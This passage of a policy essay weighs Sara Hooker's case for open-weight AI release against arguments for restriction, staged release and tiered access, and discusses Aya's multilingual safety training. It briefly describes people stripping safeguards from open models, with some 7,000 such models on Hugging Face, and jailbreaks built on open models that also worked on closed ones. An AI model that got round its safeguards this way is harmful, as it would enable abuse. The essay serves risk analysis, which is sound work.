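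The evidence is much stronger for sexual imagery. Hooker mentioned it only briefly, naming the portrayal of women and material showing child abuse. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models already posed considerable marginal risk. People had long made fake sexual images with photo-editing software, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 before the current models existed. Open models made it possible to imitate a particular person with little skill, on an ordinary phone or laptop. Models already in circulation can't feasibly be withdrawn, so defenders have to target specially adapted versions and the sites that spread the images.

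Child abuse material follows the same pattern. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic versions of it. In an earlier talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) cited the explanation of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, that offenders prefer open models because they can run them on their own devices, where nobody moderates what they do.

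This is the clearest case against an open release by Hooker's own test, because the threat model is simple, the added risk is large and the victims are real. It doesn't apply to Aya, whose models produce text, but a general defence of open weights has to do more than show that the biological argument is weak.

### The case for restriction

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* for withholding some weights. They accept that openness has so far done more good than harm in most software and AI, but they worry about future models that could help someone cause serious physical harm or disrupt essential services.

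Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its online service can repair the model or switch it off, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. It also can't make them install an improved version, and those who want to exploit the flaw have good reason not to. The company can't see what people do with their copies, so it can't suspend an abuser. Users with modest expertise can remove the safeguards or add harmful abilities, so testing the original model doesn't establish how modified versions will behave.

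Supporters of openness often reply that publishing software makes it safer, because more people find and fix its faults. Seger and colleagues doubt that this applies to AI, because a programmer can often repair a software bug quickly, while faults in a model take a lot of time and money to study and may have no reliable fix. Seger and colleagues add that attackers can learn from an open model how to get past the safeguards of closed ones, citing research in which an attack developed on open models also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* draws the opposite lesson from the same research, arguing that scientists understand how shallow these safeguards are only because they could study open weights.

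Seger and colleagues argue that developers can get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as structured access. Developers can give auditors and researchers deeper access than ordinary customers, release a model in stages, and give the public a say in how it is governed. Private weights can still leak, though. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked it within about a week.

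Hooker's argument is a good answer to anyone who would close every model because some future one might be dangerous. The evidence in 2024 gave little reason to think that a model such as Aya would help a would-be bioterrorist. Her argument is weaker against Seger and colleagues, who say much the same about the models of their time but are concerned about later ones. If a release can't be undone, clear evidence of harm may come too late to act on. Hooker hasn't said what evidence would persuade her to withhold a model's weights, or who should decide.

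### Staged and tiered release

Some recent proposals try to avoid the binary choice that Hooker complains about. Thinking Machines, an AI company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, suggests starting with limited access through an online service, widening it under monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Meanwhile, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, which Thinking Machines says "still captures most of the benefits of openness". The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

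Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do without their safeguards. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is an assessment of marginal risk, an approach with a weakness. If each developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, many releases can each be judged acceptable for adding only a little risk, while the total keeps growing. The company recognises part of this problem, saying that such a finding is important but not sufficient.

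Özcan and colleagues propose tiers based on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open. Developers would offer the riskiest ones only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or in sandboxes where researchers can experiment without seeing the weights. They concede that some models may never be safe enough for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Hooker's concern about exclusion applies most strongly here. If credentials mean a post at a well-known institution, vetting would favour people who already have access to frontier labs. A fair scheme would need a way to approve a capable researcher in Accra who has no famous employer.

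The time that staged release gives defenders depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, longer than the general gap of about four months. Defenders who get early access to a closed model may therefore have about half a year to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable one.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in automated vulnerability detection, the search for exploitable faults in software. They had seen no evidence that attackers were using open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown faults across every major operating system and browser, and had written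 working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare. The judgement may have been right in 2024, but it is weak evidence about the risk of an open model with those abilities.

### What Aya's safety training can do

Hooker's lab also worked on making its models safer. Üstün and colleagues trained a version of the first Aya model to refuse harmful requests. They had a model write refusals under safety instructions, then taught Aya to give such answers without the instructions. Human experts judged that this reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78 to 89%, depending on the language.

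Hooker co-wrote two later papers that extended this work. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts and labelled each harm as one that people everywhere would recognise or one that depended on local culture. A filter built for English is likely to miss the second kind. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) found that combining models fine-tuned separately for each language reduced harmful output by 7% compared with training one model on all the data.

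This work protects ordinary users, especially those whose languages most safety teams neglect, but it can't stop a determined person who has the weights. Casper, a co-author of the biological risk review, counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. He said that the best protections added after pre-training withstand only brief attempts to undo them. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning. Someone who adapts an Aya model to answer farmers' questions in Swahili should therefore retest its safety.

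Removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training gives longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it. Casper reported that removing biological hazard data made a model about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods did. According to Casper and colleagues, such filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language, the kind of harm Aya's safety training mostly addressed. Filtering also requires control over pre-training, which the Aya team didn't have for its first model because it built on one Google had already trained.

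### Smaller models can be riskier too

In her 2024 essay on compute thresholds, Hooker wrote that small models are "rapidly becoming more performant and riskier". She was arguing against rules that judge a model's danger by the compute used to train it, but the claim also supports both sides of the debate over open release. If many groups can train a capable small model, one lab prevents less misuse by withholding its weights. But people can also run a small open model cheaply and offline, where nobody can monitor it.

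Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model, while answering a 750-word prompt with it costs between 0.2 and 6 cents. An attacker who can download the weights avoids the training cost. The low price makes open-weight models available to criminals with little money as well as to poor universities. On balance, Hooker's claim strengthens the case for testing small models before release rather than assuming they are safe because they are small.

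### No position on a specific rule

Hooker does not appear to have publicly endorsed or opposed a specific rule on when developers may release weights. The compute thresholds she criticised determine which models get extra scrutiny, not which ones developers may release.

In the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights but did not adopt one, according to Mozilla. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing a ban, but Adaption did not. Hooker is also not among the 82 names at the head of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures in all. This is poor evidence that she disagrees with either document, since she may not have been asked to sign. But the Mozilla statement calls openness "an antidote, not a poison", which is an example of the binary view that she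 says misses a lot.
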